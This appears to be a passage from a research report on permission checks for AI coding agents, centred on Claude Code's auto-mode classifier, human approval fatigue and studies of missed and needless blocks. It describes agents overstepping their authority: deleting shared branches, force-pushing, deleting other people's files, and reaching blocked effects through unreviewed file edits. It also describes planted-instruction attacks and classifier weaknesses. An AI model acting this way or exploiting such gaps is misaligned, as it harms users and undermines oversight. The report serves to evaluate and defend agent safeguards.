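Some of Google's examples don't need a model judge. Cedar can enforce a refund limit exactly, and Dogwood can require an approval before an invoice goes out. A judge is useful when the decision depends on meaning, such as whether an email reveals unreleased results. An employee can reveal them by attaching the spreadsheet, pasting in two figures or writing that the quarter went much better than analysts expect. No list of forbidden words covers all of these, but a judge has a fair chance of recognising each one.

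Cedar Analysis can check rules against every possible request, but no tool can do this for a model judge, so nobody can list the messages it will misread. Testers can only try examples, and average accuracy is weak evidence of how the judge will handle the next unusual case. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) used model judges to decide after the fact whether agents had exceeded their authority, and a human reviewer agreed with 97% of the verdicts in a sample. The paper warns that a judge may treat something in the context as permission where a person would read the permission more narrowly. An attacker would try to create that kind of context. Silverlock makes this objection to inferred intent in general, because the text that misleads the agent can also mislead whoever is estimating what the user wanted.

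Mistakes in fixed rules are easier to repair than a judge model's. A programmer could find the faulty condition in Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate and correct it. If a judge model misreads an email, the company can reword its rule, but the new wording may also change verdicts that were correct.

The harm a wrong approval can do depends on what the judge can change. Semantic governance policies can only block calls that the company's other controls would permit, so they satisfy NVIDIA's rule that risk estimates may only tighten limits. A wrong approval leaves the company no worse off than it was with permissions alone, unless it granted broader permissions because it trusted the judge. Beyond Zero would give its engine more power. It proposes that access expand and contract with the work, and suggests that the engine could eventually skip a security-key check when the risk seems low. If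 the engine misjudged that risk, the company would lose a protection it would otherwise have had.

Google proposes combining fixed controls with defences based on reasoning. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) already recommended this, and Valente and Zalewski keep their minimum rules partly because a fully dynamic system is hard to verify. Silverlock considers Beyond Zero compatible with his own approach, which gives the agent fewer powers so that the engine has less to judge.

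For the finance agent, his Trust Ratchet could remove all outside addresses as soon as the agent opened the unreleased results. That would block the email to the investor whatever it contained, but it would also block a harmless message to a supplier later in the same task. A judge could allow the supplier's message, but it might occasionally allow the results out as well. For unreleased earnings, that risk is probably not worth taking, because one leak can break securities law, while the supplier's message can wait for a new task.

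## Human approval compared with an automatic check: Claude Code

OpenShell, Trident and Beyond Zero all send some doubtful cases to a person, which assumes that the person will examine the request and refuse a bad one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a good test of that assumption. It relied on human approval at first, but a model judge now makes most of those decisions, and Anthropic has compared the two.

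### How approval became a habit

Claude Code originally asked the user before every shell command and every file change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop examining requests because they get so many. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules are as broad as the Python rule that some OpenAI staff wrote for Codex.

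Because most commands are harmless, even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so people evidently do push back on some requests. But a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, which means the two rates don't measure the same thing. Anthropic later gathered better evidence by showing people a dangerous command and counting how many refused it.

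### Three tiers and a two-stage classifier

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, and the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a middle path between constant prompts and no checks. In August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

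Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each action falls into one of three tiers:

- **No review, because the action is safe or the user has allowed it.** This tier covers tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and commands that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
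- **No review, because the user can undo the action.** Edits to files inside the project folder run freely, since version control lets the user inspect and reverse them.
- **Review by a classifier.** A separate model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier starts with a quick filter that answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter allows an action, the action runs at once. If the filter flags it, the same model processes the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower step is rare.

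After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. Like Codex, Claude Code stops relying on that instruction after repeated refusals. It goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the prose because an agent might argue that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier, and this could sway the classifier. It removes tool results because an attacker could plant instructions in them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address for validation, and the agent obeys. The classifier never reads the file. It sees a command that sends passwords to an outside address and no user message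 asking for this. Silverlock objects that text that misleads an agent can also mislead the model judging it, but this objection is weaker here than for a judge that reads everything. Another program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious ones.

Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

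The classifier doesn't see tool results. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier therefore can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts, such as whether a code repository is public and what unsaved work a destructive command would discard.

Delegation creates another gap, similar to the one that let planted text pass between CaMeL agents. A subagent receives its task from the main agent, but the task looks like a user request to the subagent's classifier. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the handoff, while the user's real request is still visible, and reviews all of the subagent's actions when it reports back.

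### "Clean up old branches"

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeager actions and honest mistakes, because its staff had run into both. In one example adapted from its incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, which can exist on the user's computer or on a server that a team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

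The agent was trying to do the cleanup the user had asked for, but the user may have meant only the local copies. Auto mode's instructions treat the deletion as unauthorised because the request was vague, the action was irreversible, and the agent had chosen the targets itself. They also treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to start changing things.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a formal definition. Let A be the set of actions that a request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. Then an action a is overeager if

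a is not in A, and a either changes something or reads something sensitive.

The word "implicitly" makes A hard to determine, because nobody writes down the whole of it. Qu and colleagues tested how much this matters with 500 scenarios. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains scratch files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production passwords. The team prepared two versions of each request, identical except that only one included a paragraph stating what the user consented to. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios without that paragraph and in none with it. These tests ran without a permission check, so they measure the agent's own restraint.

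### What the classifier catches and misses

In March Anthropic reported error rates for the quick filter alone and for the full classifier:

| Test set | Quick filter alone | Full classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

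Auto mode's reasoning step can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it reduces needless blocks but also lets through some actions that should be blocked. On the real tool calls, it cut needless blocks from about 850, or roughly one harmless call in twelve, to 40. On the synthetic leaks, the filter missed 18 and the reasoning step released another 39.

The 17% figure matters most, since overeager actions are what the classifier is for, but it comes from only 52 cases. It corresponds to about nine misses. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p in a sample of n cases is

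(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With p = 9/52 and n = 52, this gives a range of roughly 9% to 30% for the true miss rate.

The interval accounts only for chance variation, and the way Anthropic collected the cases adds uncertainty. Anthropic included a case only if an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing, and those may be harder to recognise. The set also can't show whether people or the classifier do better, since some cases were included because a person had refused them.

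In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for everything similar. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found made the results worse overall. Dogwood's share-sale rule avoids the problem by tying each approval to an exact operation, which is much harder to do when the tool is a shell.

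### A dangerous command for 1,053 testers

In August Anthropic published a comparison of people and auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

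The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
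| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review whatever the classifier allows would have stopped 943 commands in this study, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Fatigue explains only a small part of the approvals. Even at the early refusal rate, testers would have refused about 180 dangerous commands and approved more than 870.

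The testers had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and they had no real database to lose. A developer whose production system was at risk might read more closely. But people also tend to be more careful when they know someone is watching. The study counted only dangerous commands, so a check that refused everything would score 100%. The 0.4% rate of needless blocks suggests that auto mode doesn't simply refuse everything, but that figure comes from an earlier version and different data.

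Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that it would still have let 11% of the commands through. Those commands were obviously dangerous. Whether an action like the branch deletion is overeager depends on what the user meant, and the March miss rate for overeager actions was 17%.

### Flagged sessions and planted instructions

Anthropic also studied real use, where people have something to lose. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action on the level of damaging a production system without the user's explicit request, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

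These percentages describe flagged sessions, and the share of all sessions that get flagged could differ between the two modes. Suppose the monitoring flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the higher rate of serious harm, at 7.2 of every 10,000 sessions compared with 6.3 for manual approval. Users also choose their mode, and people working on fragile production systems may prefer manual approval. The comparison is still evidence that manual approval lets serious accidents through in practice as well as in a test environment.

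For prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned a test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against several models in Claude Code and against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex:

| Agent | Successful attacks, automatic check on | Successful attacks, no checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average for the latest Claude models |
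| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The right-hand column suggests that the Claude models themselves explain auto mode's 0 out of 720. They resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so it had almost nothing left to stop. Attacks on the model used with Codex's Auto-review succeeded about one time in five without the reviewer, and less than a third as often with it. The test therefore compares whole products fairly well but gives little evidence of which reviewer is better. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

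None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but if they were all independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The ten runs of each scenario are closely related, however, and if only the 72 scenarios count as separate trials, the limit rises to about 4%. The attackers had also tuned their texts against an older Claude model, not auto mode itself. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

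Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved prompt injection. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) shared a report from security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Researchers outside Anthropic have concentrated on vague requests, and their results are much worse for the classifier. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine operations work with clear goals but unclear limits. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because it doesn't review edits to files in the project folder. The agent often used these edits to get the same effect when the usual command was unavailable. But the classifier also missed 70% of such actions that it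 did check. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose ambiguous requests on purpose.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running the same requests in November on newer versions of three products. The checkers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code, a coding agent from China. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting another person's files, and the checker approves.

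It is a little unfair to call all of these misses. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. No reader of the conversation could have known it, although a cautious one might have asked. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to Alex, and submitted the same actions again:

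| Checker | Out-of-scope actions missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

One sentence reduced both missed actions and needless blocks, which changing the threshold cannot do. Stronger models did not have that effect. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to miss far fewer actions as Claude Code's checker, but only because it declined to answer every time it reached the reasoning step, and Claude Code blocks an action when the checker gives no answer. Needless blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a set of 224 harmless actions.

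The table also shows that a model's verdicts on the same actions can vary. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of its 24 out-of-scope actions during the original runs, 16 when Yang and colleagues resubmitted them for this comparison, and 10 in another repetition.

Codex's remaining errors came instead from its reviewer recognising the limit but letting an action's low risk outweigh it. The reviewer rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible.

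Yang and colleagues also measured what the checker misses when tool results are hidden from it. A command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, and the owner's name appears in an earlier result. Using a procedure modelled on Qwen Code's checker, with the limits stated, models missed 60% of the wrong cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. The test included no attacker, so it doesn't show how much protection against planted instructions a company would lose by showing the checker tool results.

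The greatest benefit came from stating the limits before any check ran. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. However, the researchers took the sentences stating the limits from the benchmark's answer key, and a hurried user will write something less complete. Still, the experiment shows that the user, unlike the classifier, knows whose files were meant.

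### Independent studies of approval fatigue

Survey evidence supports Anthropic's account of users approving actions inattentively. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code agents wrote, so care with code doesn't seem to carry over to actions. Developers who had heard of security incidents or bad practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who hadn't.

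*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If that is true, people save their attention for the requests that need it, which an overall approval rate doesn't show. These figures are self-reported, though, and may overstate how careful people are, since most people would rather describe themselves that way.

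Records of actual behaviour show a similar drift in code review, a related task. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the added trust. But Yu and colleagues think the fall in comments points to habit, because reviewers who had only gained confidence could have kept looking as closely as before.

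Fewer prompts may not restore people's attention. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and passed on only ten, including all seven excessive ones, and people blocked 53.9% of the seven. Cutting the prompts almost in half brought no improvement, although 18 prompts in about eleven minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

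A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was about to act, and they blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions.

Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6%, but the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. In particular, Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user is travelling, while a tester in Claude Code had to work out what a command would do. Some approvals in Yan's study may also not have been mistakes. A person who accepts an offer of $12 travel insurance has authorised the purchase, even though the original request didn't mention it.

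### Decisions worth a person's attention

The testers approved most dangerous commands even at the start, so the content of the prompt must matter as well as fatigue. Asking people less often would address only the fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show just a raw command on a single line.

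People respond to problems they can see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily identified the faulty work when a visible test failed, but they often missed silent defects and remained confident. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact changes an agent has made to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets.

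Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Claude Code allows this by applying a user's explicit "ask" and "deny" rules before the classifier. A company can therefore leave routine commands to auto mode and require a person to review anything that touches the production database. This review is useful when the person knows something the classifier doesn't. For example, an owner who knows which database the customers depend on can correct a mistake that the classifier can't detect. The 1,053 sessions suggest that a person who reads only the command the classifier checks would add almost nothing.

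Such a prompt also has to show what the command would affect. At PocketOS, Crane might well have approved a request that showed only the volume's identifier, because the agent was supposed to be working in staging. He would have had much more reason to refuse if the prompt had shown that the volume belonged to production.
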